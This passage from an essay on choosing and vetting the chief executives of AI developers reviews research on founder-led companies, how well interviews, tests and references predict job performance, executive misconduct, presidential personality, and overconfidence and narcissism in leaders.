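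A company's results may affect whether its founder keeps the job, so Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira tried to separate cause from effect. They used the number of people who founded each company and the share of them who had died. Both influence whether a founder is still in charge, but recent profits cannot change either one. They concluded that founders improved performance, and that a simple comparison understates the effect because founders were more likely to hand over the job after good years. The method assumes that neither factor affects profits in any other way, which is questionable because a company with several founders may start out with more skills.

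Both studies cover only companies that grew large enough to study, so their averages leave out the thousands of founders who fail before their companies go public. Mukunda made the point more generally to the podcast host Dandekar in *Gautam Mukunda... on "Picking Presidents" and leadership*, saying that people copy the most successful organizations without seeing all the others that took the same gambles and lost.

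Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old, and fewer than a quarter led it to a stock market listing. Investors often pushed founders out, even after successes, because a company that has finished its product and raised more money needs different skills. In Wasserman's later study of 6,130 start-ups, each additional form of control that founders kept, whether over the board or the chief executive's job, went with a 17 to 22 percent lower valuation from investors.

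Wasserman's figures are hard to compare directly with Fahlenbrach's because they cover young private companies, valued at what investors would pay for them. But they suggest why founders who run listed companies appear to do so well. The founders still in charge by then are a small group whose companies survived and whose investors had not replaced them.

### What a wider spread does to the odds

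Two groups of leaders could do equally well on average, but with results in one group twice as spread out. If results in both groups follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of the steadier leaders will do at least two of their group's standard deviations worse than average. About 16 percent of the more variable leaders will do at least that badly, because the same result is only one of their own group's standard deviations below average. About 16 percent of them will also do at least that much better than average.

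If the groups were the same size, the group with more varied results would therefore supply about seven times as many stars as the steadier one, despite being no better on average. This is one reason founders can dominate lists of admired chief executives even if founding a company does not predict running one well.

Doubling the spread is only an illustration, and Quigley and colleagues found much smaller differences. The next table shows the same calculation for their three ratios.

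| Spread compared with the steadier group | Chance of a result at least 2 standard deviations below average | Chance of a result at least 3 below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.13 times | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 1.24 times | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| 1.31 times | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 times | 15.9% | 6.7% |

A modest difference in spread matters most at the extremes. A group whose results vary 31 percent more is nearly three times as likely to do two standard deviations worse than average, and about eight times as likely to do three worse. Extreme results are more common in real profits than in a bell curve, so these multiples are rough.

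How much the worst outcomes matter depends on who bears the loss. A venture capitalist who backs 50 founders can lose no more than the money invested in each, and one enormous success can cover all the losses, so a wider spread of results is good for that investor. In *Extended Interview*, a conversation with the blogger Eric, Mukunda named two situations that favor an unfiltered leader. One is when losses are limited and gains are unlimited, and the other is desperation, such as when a company is on the edge of bankruptcy.

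The calculation changes if a loss is permanent and falls on people outside the company, as it might after a serious accident with a powerful AI system. One company's success does not undo such harm at another. Suppose there are eight developers with independent results, and a result at least two of the steadier group's standard deviations below average means irreversible harm. The chance that at least one developer causes such harm is about 17 percent if their leaders come from the steadier group, 27 to 40 percent with the spreads that Quigley and colleagues measured, and 75 percent if the spread is double the steadier group's. A founder who is a good bet for investors can therefore be a bad one for everyone else. Mukunda has given similar advice about presidents. He told Dandekar that the United States can do without another Lincoln but must avoid "the anti Abraham Lincoln", and Legal Business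 quoted his warning against passing over a reliably good leader to chase a brilliant one.

Some people reply that exceptional stakes call for exceptional leaders. Mukunda agrees that gambling on such a leader makes sense when the old ways have stopped working. He cites Winston Churchill, whose unusual views on fighting Germany became British policy in 1940. Nobody has led a company through the development of technology like this before, so years of rising through a company may teach the wrong lessons. A filter that rewards only growth could also produce one leader like Buchanan after another, each reliably giving investors what they asked for.

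The disagreement is mostly about what would happen under ordinary, competent leaders. Someone who expects AI development to end in disaster under such leaders has a reason to accept a wider spread of possible results, as Britain did in 1940. Someone who thinks competent leaders would probably manage has little to gain from that. Even if the pessimist is right, the possible harm may outweigh the possible benefit when several companies compete, because one reckless leader may be enough to cause a disaster, and an excellent leader at another company may be unable to prevent it if rivals carry on.

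### Where the leaders of AI developers fit

Most of the founders who run AI developers, such as Zuckerberg and Musk, are unfiltered by Mukunda's standard. Sundar Pichai, who worked at Google for 11 years before becoming its chief executive, is clearly filtered. Hassabis and Eddie Wu fall in between. Both are founders, but Hassabis had spent nine years at Google before his promotion, and Wu had spent 24 years at Alibaba.

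Investors judged even these unfiltered founders each time they funded a company. Altman had also run the start-up investor Y Combinator before he became OpenAI's chief executive, so people in the industry knew how he worked. Colleagues judged the founders too. Good AI researchers are scarce and can easily move, and Amodei could start Anthropic partly because others at OpenAI were willing to leave with him. Other founders lost their positions when their companies fell behind competitors.

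These judges were looking for people who could raise money, attract talent and build strong models quickly. Some of the researchers who joined Anthropic also cared about safety, so they probably gave it some weight in judging Amodei. Investors and rivals had little reason to find out how a founder would treat a director who disagreed, or whether the founder would hold back a profitable but dangerous product. Mukunda's view of businesspeople who run for president also applies to founders, since success in one field tests for different qualities than the next job requires.

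The founders' conduct in office has since shown more about them, but it can't be used to screen them out unless someone has the power to act on it. Mukunda told Dandekar that filtration ends once a president takes office, because presidents control the parties that are supposed to do the filtering. Zuckerberg is in a similar position because he controls the votes that elect his own directors.

Because the companies are young, their boards will also have had limited time to assess the next generation of leaders. An executive who joined Anthropic in its first year, 2021, would easily count as an insider in Quigley and colleagues' study, but by late 2026 the company would have had only five years to screen them. Until these companies are older, promoting from within will protect them less against a bad surprise than it protects a company like General Electric.

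## What can be learned about a candidate beforehand

A board that has watched an executive for 20 years can judge that person from experience. The boards of young AI developers, and anyone considering an outsider or a founder, have to rely on interviews, tests, the candidate's record and what other people say. Psychologists have measured how well these methods work for ordinary jobs, where thousands of people do similar work. There is less research on chief executives and presidents, because there are fewer of them and people disagree about which ones did well.

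### How well each method predicts performance

Psychologists rate a method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores predict no better than drawing lots, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. If a method's validity is 0.42, candidates who score one standard deviation above average typically perform 0.42 standard deviations above average. The square of the validity, here about 18 percent, is the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for.

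Measuring validity is hard because employers only see the later performance of the people they hired. If a company hires only applicants with high test scores, their scores will be so similar that they barely correlate with performance, even if the test was good at screening out weaker applicants. Researchers therefore adjust their figures upward for this "range restriction". In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of adjusted validities that became the standard reference.

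In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of these adjustments were far too large. If a company hires the top half of applicants on a test and considers nothing else, the spread of scores among those hired is about 60 percent of the spread among all applicants, and the correct adjustment raises the test's estimated validity by two-thirds. But in about 80 percent of studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees, who had been hired in some other way. The adjustment in those studies should usually be less than 10 percent, but earlier researchers had applied the large adjustment to all of them.

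The methods differ in how closely they resemble the job. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is a free-form conversation. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the actual job, and in an assessment center, trained raters watch candidates do simulated management tasks. Integrity tests are questionnaires about honesty and attitudes to breaking rules.

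*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates of validity. Validity varies between workplaces, and the last column of the table gives the figure it should exceed in about nine out of ten.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Low end across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
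| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Assessment center | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience in the job | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Two of these figures have since changed. A review of 113 studies from this century put the validity of ability tests at only 0.23, perhaps because modern jobs depend more on teamwork. Sackett and colleagues raised their estimate for assessment centers to 0.33, because ratings of managers' performance are less reliable than they had assumed. Other psychologists, including In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth, think the new estimates adjust too little for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues reply that the effect is large only when an employer hired very selectively and used a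 method that closely resembles the one being tested. If the critics are partly right, the true values lie between the two columns.

In either case, an unstructured interview predicts much less than a structured one, and years of experience predict almost nothing. Mukunda argues for experienced presidents mainly because a long career gives other people a chance to observe the candidate, so this finding doesn't contradict him. Combining methods also helps, and Sackett and colleagues calculated that six common methods together reach a validity of about 0.61.

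Integrity tests, perhaps the most relevant to vetting, may predict misconduct less well than their average validity suggests. In 2012 Chad Van Iddekinge and three co-authors found that the tests predicted misconduct fairly well when employees reported their own, but much less well, with a correlation of about 0.15, when the evidence came from other people or company records. Some of the apparent validity may therefore come from people being equally frank or guarded on the test and in reporting their own misconduct.

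### What a better method gains

Suppose a board appoints the highest-scoring of five candidates. If scores follow a bell curve, the top score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in performance over choosing at random is 1.16 times the validity of the selection method. That is about 0.49 standard deviations for a structured interview (0.42 × 1.16), 0.36 for either an ability test or an integrity test, and 0.22 for an unstructured interview.

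These gains are modest. If a board compares two candidates using a structured interview, the one with the higher score will perform better about 64 percent of the time. With an unstructured interview the figure is 56 percent, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

The more accurately a selection method predicts performance, the less likely it is to pick a very poor performer. A randomly chosen candidate has a 2.3 percent chance of performing at least two standard deviations below average. Choosing the best of five candidates by unstructured interview cuts that to about 1.2 percent, and using a structured interview cuts it to about 0.4 percent. These reductions apply only to the kind of performance that the interview predicts. A method that identifies people who run a business well may be useless for finding out who would hide a safety problem.

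The expected gain from a structured interview also grows with the number of candidates, from 0.24 standard deviations with two to 0.49 with five and 0.65 with ten. It is zero with one candidate, however good the interview is.

The calculation also assumes that the candidates differ as much as ordinary applicants do. If the finalists for a chief executive's job differ only half as much, the gain is half as large. The validities come mostly from jobs with a supervisor who rates the employee's work, and a chief executive has no such supervisor.

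### Interviews with candidates for chief executive

The most direct evidence on executives comes from ghSMART, a consulting firm that assesses managers for private equity and venture capital investors. *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) studied the firm's reports on 316 candidates for chief executive between 2000 and 2006. In structured interviews of about four hours, interviewers asked candidates about every stage of life from childhood on and for specific examples of what they had done. They then graded each candidate on 30 characteristics, such as persistence, listening skills and integrity.

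At 219 of the 258 companies, ghSMART assessed only one person, so the assessment was closer to vetting a candidate than to choosing among several. Investors kept 93 percent of the chief executives who were already in the post and hired 45 percent of the other candidates.

Kaplan and colleagues then looked at how the 224 people who got or kept the job performed. The investors judged 81 of them, and rated 46 percent of those successful. In buyouts, where investors take over an established company, candidates with higher grades generally did better. Traits concerned with getting things done, such as efficiency and persistence, mattered most. Among buyout chief executives with the top grade for efficiency, 93 percent succeeded, compared with 50 percent of the rest. Respect for others, listening skills and openness to criticism made no clear difference.

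These results come from small samples, including investors' verdicts on only 32 buyout chief executives. Kaplan and colleagues also tested 30 traits against three measures of success in two kinds of company, and about nine of those 180 tests would look significant by chance alone. The investors had ordered the assessments, so a good report may have influenced their later verdicts. This is less of a worry because the main results for buyouts mostly held when Kaplan and colleagues added public information such as stock market listings and bankruptcies.

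The results were much weaker for companies with venture capital backing, which are more like AI developers. Only about half of the traits were associated with success. Candidates with higher grades for teamwork or for keeping their commitments regardless of personal sacrifice did worse. On the measure that included public information, each step up in the grade for commitments was associated with a success rate about 11 percentage points lower. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the head of a small company may need to drop tasks quickly. With so many tests, the result could also be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that leaders who keep promises are more successful by investors' standards.

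Grades for integrity didn't predict success either. The average was 3.6 out of 4, and most candidates scored close to the maximum, so the grades hardly distinguished between them. Success also meant a good result for investors, which a dishonest executive can deliver for years. The finding therefore doesn't show whether a long interview can detect dishonesty.

Kaplan and Sorensen (2021), in *Are CEOs Different?*, extended the work to 2,603 assessments for several kinds of top job. Among candidates for the same post, those with greater general ability and better interpersonal skills were more likely to get it. Because the earlier study linked success to general ability and execution, they suggest that boards give too much weight to interpersonal skills. That conclusion depends on what a board wants. Openness to criticism may add little to a buyout's profits but matter a great deal to a researcher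 who has to tell the chief executive that a model isn't safe to release.

Tests of ability and character taken early in life are even less useful for choosing among executives. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used records from the Swedish military, which tested nearly every man in the country at age 18. The data cover 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom later became chief executives. A psychologist interviewed each conscript and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. This rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than the written ability test or height did.

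The typical chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for ability and the top 5 percent on a combination of all three measures. But for every one of these chief executives, more than 100 managers had a better combination than the typical one and never ran a large company during the seven years that Adams and colleagues studied. Founders scored slightly lower than chief executives of nonfamily companies. Among chief executives who moved between companies, the three measures explained almost none of the differences in how they managed. A low score might therefore be a reason to look harder at a candidate, but a high score doesn't help much in choosing between two people who have both come close to the top.

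### Past conduct and later misconduct

Interviews depend on what candidates say about themselves, so some researchers have looked at what executives did outside work. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, found that chief executives and chief financial officers with a legal record were more likely to commit accounting fraud. The offenses included speeding, drunk driving and domestic violence. In a 2011 draft, Davidson and colleagues compared 110 companies that the US securities regulator had accused of fraud with 110 similar companies. When the fraud began, 20 percent of chief executives at the accused companies had a record, compared with 5 percent at the others.

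Davidson and colleagues also checked which chief executives owned expensive cars, boats and houses. Those who did were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but other people at their companies were more likely to, and accidental accounting errors were also more common. Both problems grew worse the longer these chief executives stayed. The researchers interpret this as a sign of looser control, but caution that their samples were small and included only frauds that regulators had caught.

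A fourfold difference is a weak basis for screening because fraud is rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 chief executives commit accounting fraud. If 20 percent of those 20 have a record, and 5 percent of the other 980 do, then four who commit fraud and 49 who don't would have a record. Only four of the 53 with a record, or about 8 percent, would be committing fraud, and 16 of the 20 committing fraud would have no record.

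In 2015 hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a website for married people who want affairs. *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) matched the names and billing addresses of paying customers with police officers, financial advisers, executives and people the securities regulator had sued. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer was a customer were more than twice as likely to have misstated their accounts or faced a shareholder lawsuit.

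The pattern was similar in the other groups. Among Chicago police officers with records of misconduct, 2.9 percent had paid accounts, compared with 1.3 percent of similar officers without such records. For financial advisers, the figures were 3.3 and 1.4 percent. An earlier draft by Griffin and colleagues, *Do Personal Ethics Influence Corporate Ethics?* (2016), found no link between misconduct and the accounts of executives below the top two posts. That makes it more likely that the connection lies with the leaders themselves than with companies that attract unethical people at every level.

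These findings are evidence that people carry some habits from private life into work, but they are of little use for vetting, because about 97 percent of the police officers and advisers with misconduct records had no paid account. A board that screened for infidelity would miss nearly everyone it was looking for and would pry into the private lives of many people who would never have caused trouble.

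Past conduct at work is a better guide. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that American financial advisers with a record of misconduct were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is how a candidate has treated staff who raised safety concerns, or whether the candidate has told directors and regulators the truth when it was to their disadvantage.

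### Judging presidents from their biographies

Voters can't give presidential candidates a four-hour structured interview, so scholars have tried to predict performance from the candidates' lives. The best-known attempt, political scientist James David Barber's *The Presidential Character* (1972), sorted presidents by how much energy they put into the job and whether they seemed to enjoy it. Barber thought the dangerous type was the "active-negative" president, who works hard but gets little pleasure from the job and treats opposition as a personal threat. He put Woodrow Wilson, Herbert Hoover and Lyndon Johnson in this group because each clung to a failing policy. He also included Richard Nixon and warned that he could do the same. The Watergate scandal, which forced Nixon to resign in 1974, made Barber famous.

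The political scientist Alexander George published a long critique of Barber in 1974. He wasn't hostile to the approach, and had written a psychological biography of Woodrow Wilson with his wife, Juliette George. But he objected that Barber sorted presidents by visible behavior and then inferred their deeper motives, which the behavior doesn't establish. Two people can both look driven and unhappy for different reasons and respond differently to a crisis. Many presidents are also mixtures of Barber's types.

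Later work supported George's doubts. Barber had classed Dwight Eisenhower as passive, but in 1982 the political scientist Fred Greenstein used Eisenhower's private papers to show that he was very active behind the scenes. Another political scientist, Jeffrey Tulis, applied Barber's criteria to Abraham Lincoln and concluded that he was an active-negative, so voters who used the scheme as a filter would have rejected the president historians rate most highly.

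Dean Simonton tried to measure personality more systematically. In the 1980s he took descriptions of presidents from biographies, removed identifying details, and had raters score them on a standard list of adjectives. Only one personality trait, which he called "intellectual brilliance," consistently predicted historians' ratings of the presidents. But the descriptions still reflected the biographers' opinions, and writers who admire a president may be more likely to describe him as brilliant.

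The psychologists Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer asked more than 100 biographers and other experts to fill in a long personality questionnaire about the president they had studied, describing him as he was in the five years before he took office. The presidents whom historians considered great tended to be more assertive, ambitious and open to new ideas and experiences, and less straightforward.

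That last result is awkward for vetting, since candor is one of the first things people look for in a leader. It might mean that a president needs some guile to get laws through Congress. But the experts knew how each presidency had turned out, which may have influenced their judgments. And with only about 40 presidents, a few unusual cases could produce the pattern. These studies are more useful for describing past presidents than for choosing the next one.

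### The Goldwater rule

In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not. Most had never met him, and some offered diagnoses. Goldwater sued the magazine and its editor, and a jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages.

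Under the Goldwater rule, which the American Psychiatric Association adopted in 1973, psychiatrists may not give a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. They can still explain a condition in general terms. The association wanted to protect public figures from careless diagnoses and psychiatry from the embarrassment of getting them wrong. The rule also protects people with mental illness, many of whom do demanding jobs well, from the assumption that a diagnosis makes someone unfit.

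The Goldwater Rule bars psychiatrists from giving a professional opinion on public figures they have not examined. Some psychiatrists argue that a duty to warn the public should override the rule when a leader seems dangerous. In 2018, the psychologists Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam disputed its assumption that a personal interview is always the best evidence. They argued that for some traits, a record of past behavior and the accounts of people who know the person well can be at least as informative, because people often lack insight into themselves or hide things from an interviewer.

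The objection is reasonable as far as evidence goes, but a board doesn't need a diagnosis to act. Directors can establish that a chief executive gave two of them conflicting accounts of the same event, and judge whether that is acceptable, without deciding why it happened. A diagnosis made from a distance adds little to that finding and is much easier to dispute.

### Testing the leaders of AI developers

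Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership at the Swiss business school IMD, argued for psychological testing in IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023). He wrote it just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. In his view, traits such as narcissism and overconfidence can help the head of an ordinary technology company but are dangerous in someone who controls a technology that could be as destructive as a nuclear weapon. The US military screens people who handle nuclear weapons, and Watkins thought the leaders of AI companies should meet a comparable standard.

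Watkins included a sample test, offered only as an illustration, that covers impulse control, mistrust, empathy, substance use, aggression and several kinds of mental illness. People would rate how often statements such as "I am a risk-taker" apply to them. He noted that trained psychologists carry out the real assessments. He also questioned Altman's fitness, citing Altman's remarks to start-up founders about stocking up for disasters. Those remarks are weak evidence, because many people prepare for emergencies and doing so is not a sign of any of the traits on the list.

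Even a good test for a rare trait can flag more people without the trait than with it. A trait's base rate is the share of people in a group who have it. Suppose 5 percent of candidates have a trait that should disqualify them, and a test catches 70 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. For 1,000 candidates, the results would be as follows.

| | Has the trait | Doesn't have it | Total |
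|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the candidate | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Test clears the candidate | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 people the test flags (about 27 percent) have the trait. The test is still informative, since a flag raises the probability that someone has the trait from 5 to 27 percent and a clear result lowers it to under 2 percent. But a board that rejected everyone the test flagged would be wrong about nearly three-quarters of them.

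The share of flagged candidates who have the trait depends heavily on the base rate. If 20 percent of candidates had the trait, 64 percent of those flagged would have it. Founders of AI companies, who were not screened for the job, might have a higher rate than other executives. Nobody has measured their rate, and eight or so leaders would be too few for a reliable estimate.

With a group that small, the errors would also be very visible. If all eight leaders of the developers described earlier took the test, and the base rate was 5 percent, the test would have a 55 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them and an 11 percent chance of passing at least one who had the trait.

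False alarms do little harm in the military, which can move a flagged officer to another job and replace him with someone equally well trained. A strict test therefore makes sense there, and it could also make sense when a board has several good candidates for a vacant post, since rejecting a suitable person is far less harmful than appointing an unsuitable one could be. It is much harder to justify removing a founder because of a test whose alarms are mostly false.

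Leaders could also prepare for the test. Kaplan and colleagues cite research finding that faking did surprisingly little damage to the validity of personality and integrity tests. But that research mostly concerns ordinary applicants and employees, who have less to lose and can't hire coaches as easily as the head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone would also need the authority to make a founder take the test and to act on the result.

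### References, documents and former colleagues

People who have worked with a candidate can provide similar information at a much lower cost. In Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, reference checks had a validity of 0.26 and ratings by colleagues had a validity of 0.49, almost as high as that of structured interviews. Both figures may be too high, for the reasons Sackett and colleagues gave. But reviews from 2010 and 2011 found that other people's ratings of someone's personality predict job performance better than the person's own ratings do.

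Ordinary references do worse than colleagues' ratings partly because the candidate chooses who gives them. Former employers may also fear a lawsuit if they are frank, or be glad to see the person go. A board can reduce these problems by finding its own sources, especially people who once reported to the candidate or who left after a disagreement. Asking everyone the same questions about specific events makes the calls more like structured interviews.

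This evidence is most useful in combination with a test. Suppose former colleagues describe a serious incident for 60 percent of people who have the disqualifying trait and 10 percent of those who don't. If the test has flagged a candidate, such a report raises the probability of the trait from 27 to 69 percent. If the colleagues report nothing serious, the probability falls to 14 percent. Without the test, a report of an incident would raise the probability from 5 to 24 percent, so a few phone calls could provide nearly as much information as the test. These figures assume that errors in the two sources are independent, which is more plausible for a questionnaire and a former colleague than for two questionnaires.

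Colleagues may have grudges or want the job themselves, so a board also needs documents. Emails, board minutes, court files and regulators' findings show what a person did and when, so they are harder to dismiss than an opinion. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had some evidence of this kind in memos about Altman from a senior colleague, though an outside law firm later concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

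Documents can leave room for disagreement. In 2018 the US securities regulator accused Elon Musk of misleading investors by tweeting that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. Musk settled without admitting or denying the charge, paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years. In 2023 a jury found him not liable in a shareholders' lawsuit over the same tweets. The tweets are public, so the disagreement is about how to judge them, which a personality test wouldn't settle.

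Companies can also keep former colleagues quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to their shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements. A board or investor would need to know whether the people who left were free to speak before relying on a lack of complaints.

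The best time to gather this evidence about a founder is before a large investment, when the founder needs the money and investors can ask for documents and introductions. Investors already ask for these to find out whether a founder can build a company. Asking former colleagues how the founder handled bad news and disagreement would add a few hours.

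## Overconfidence, narcissism and what power does to people

A test or reference check is more useful when the trait it looks for is common among the candidates. Troublesome traits may be more common among leaders than among other people, because competition for top jobs may favor people who have them and power may bring them out later. Careful selection can help only with traits a candidate already has. If power brings out these traits, even a well-chosen leader needs closer monitoring the longer they hold the job.

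Researchers have focused on three traits. Overconfidence means overrating one's own judgment or the odds of success. Narcissism in this research is an ordinary personality trait rather than a mental disorder. People who score high on it feel superior, expect special treatment and want admiration. Psychopathic traits include boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of concern for others, and many people have some of them without ever being violent.

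### Why a contest favors risk-takers

*Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models promotion as a contest. The board can't observe managers' ability directly, so it infers ability from their results and promotes whoever seems most able. Overconfident managers underestimate the risk of their projects and so take more risk than they realize. Greater risk produces more very good and very bad results, but only the very good ones win the contest. Overconfident managers therefore become chief executive more often than rational ones, even when the directors act entirely in the shareholders' interest.

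This effect can be strong. Suppose a company has 100 equally able managers whose results follow a bell curve. Eighty are cautious, and 20 take risks that double the spread of their results without changing the average. The company promotes anyone whose result is at least two of the cautious group's standard deviations above average. The odds are the same as for the steady and variable leaders compared earlier, so on average 1.8 cautious managers and 3.2 risk-takers qualify. About 64 percent of those promoted are risk-takers, and that share rises if the company sets a higher threshold.

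| Result needed for promotion | Cautious managers promoted | Risk-takers promoted | Risk-takers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average or better | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 12.7 | 6.2 | 33% |
| 2 above | 1.8 | 3.2 | 64% |
| 3 above | 0.1 | 1.3 | 93% |

Promoted managers keep their habits in the new job. In any given period, about 5 percent of the 100 managers would have a result at least two standard deviations below average, compared with about 11 percent of those promoted. Even if the risk-takers were worse managers, with an average result half a standard deviation below that of their cautious colleagues, they would still get about 54 percent of the promotions when promotion requires a result at least two standard deviations above average.

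In Goel and Thakor's model, some overconfidence in a chief executive helps shareholders, because a chief executive who dislikes risk would otherwise turn down projects they want. Beyond a certain point, overconfidence reduces the company's value, and the board fires chief executives who are far too confident as well as those who are far too timid. Overconfident chief executives also spend too little on gathering information, because they already trust their beliefs.

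There is some evidence that the contest works this way. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, a follow-up to the model, reported that overconfident chief executives are disproportionately likely to work in innovative industries and to stay there until retirement. This fits the idea that boards in those industries value such executives, though overconfident people may also prefer to work there.

Founders face a harsher version of the contest, since few are still in charge by the time their companies are large. Skill matters too, unlike in the example. But if some founders take much bigger risks than others, big risk-takers will make up a far larger share of the survivors than of the original group.

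### Who gets to lead and who leads well

Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, combined earlier studies to measure separately how narcissism relates to being seen as a leader and to leading effectively. Narcissism had a correlation of 0.16 with being seen as a leader (18 samples, 3,131 people) and 0.03, or practically zero, with leading effectively (32 samples, 5,593 people).

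Even the first correlation, 0.16, is small. If a group had to choose one of two people as its leader, it would choose the more narcissistic one about 55 percent of the time. Narcissists have this advantage because they tend to be outgoing, and groups favor outgoing people as leaders. Extraversion had a correlation of 0.55 with narcissism and 0.33 with being seen as a leader. Multiplying the two gives 0.18, which is enough to account for the full 0.16. Among equally outgoing people, narcissists were no more likely than others to become leaders.

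Narcissists also seem to make their best impression early. The correlation between narcissism and being seen as a leader was 0.18 among people who had known each other for less than a week and 0.09 among those who had known each other longer, although the difference could be chance. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, members of discussion groups at first found the narcissists confident and entertaining, but thought them arrogant and cold after several weeks of meetings. Former colleagues will have seen behavior that a board is likely to miss if it meets a narcissistic candidate only twice.

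Narcissism has a correlation of 0.29 with people's ratings of their own leadership, but only 0.04 with their supervisors' ratings. Grijalva and colleagues also found, in six samples of working adults, that leaders with a middling level of narcissism did best. These findings come mainly from ordinary workplaces and universities, and undergraduates made up 12 of the 18 samples on who becomes a leader. Nobody knows how well the results describe people competing to run very large companies.

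Psychopathic traits show a similar pattern. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples. People with these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders, slightly less effective in the role, and clearly worse at inspiring and developing the people who work for them (transformational leadership). Men with these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and got slightly better ratings, whereas women with them were no more likely to become leaders and got worse ratings.

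Landay and colleagues concluded that worry about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown". Credé went further in a 2018 Iowa State University news release, saying there was no evidence that psychopaths fill executive suites. Many people believe otherwise because of a claim that 21 percent of corporate professionals have clinical levels of psychopathic traits. Ethical Systems' *Are Jerks More Likely to Have Workplace Power?* traced that figure to one study of 261 people in supply chain management.

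In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms wrote that employees strongly disliked bosses with psychopathic traits, and that organizations fail to screen out men who have them. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites a meta-analysis that linked psychopathy to the number of leadership positions people had held but not to whether their peers saw them as leaders. One possible reason is that people who make appointments are easier to impress than the candidate's coworkers.

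More recent work has mostly found harm. An analysis of 166 samples, covering 49,350 people, linked psychopathic traits to worse job performance, according to PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*. The review *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?* reports that boldness goes with effective leadership in some studies, while other psychopathic traits go with abusive management, unethical decisions and staff who speak up less. Most of the studies it covers are single surveys in which people described themselves, so they can't show whether the traits or the outcomes came first. The link to staff speaking up less would worry an AI developer most, because its leaders depend on staff to tell them about safety problems.

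### Measuring leaders who won't take a test

Chief executives rarely fill in personality questionnaires for researchers, but Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey tested the confidence of chief financial officers in the United States. They asked the officers to predict the stock market's return and to give a range they were 80 percent sure would contain it. The actual return fell inside the range only 36 percent of the time.

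The best-known measure of overconfidence in chief executives uses their stock options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price for up to ten years. If the fixed price is $50 and the shares trade at $70, a chief executive can make $20 a share by buying and selling at once, but gives up the chance of a larger profit. Someone whose salary, reputation and savings all depend on one company should usually take the profit well before the option runs out. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept an option until its final year even though the shares stood at least 40 percent above the fixed price.

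Malmendier and Tate found in 2008 that the odds of making an acquisition were 65 percent higher under overconfident chief executives. That would raise a 20 percent chance of an acquisition in a given year to about 29 percent. The difference was largest when the company bought a business in another industry and didn't need to raise outside money. The buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.9 percent around the announcement when the chief executive was overconfident, compared with 0.12 percent for the others.

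Chief executives may hold their options for reasons other than overconfidence. Some might know good news that the market doesn't, but Malmendier and Tate found that those who waited generally did no better than if they had cashed in and bought an index fund. Others may tolerate risk well, or feel that cashing in would alarm investors or annoy the board. Malmendier and Tate got similar results when they instead counted how often journalists called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" rather than "cautious" or "reliable". Journalists may call chief executives confident because they make big acquisitions, so the two measures together are better evidence than either alone.

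Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied narcissism in 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies from 1992 to 2004. Executives scored higher if the annual report carried a large photograph of them alone, if they said "I" rather than "we" more often in interviews, and if they were paid more relative to the company's second-highest-paid executive. Companies run by higher scorers changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme results, both good and bad. On average they did no better or worse than the rest.

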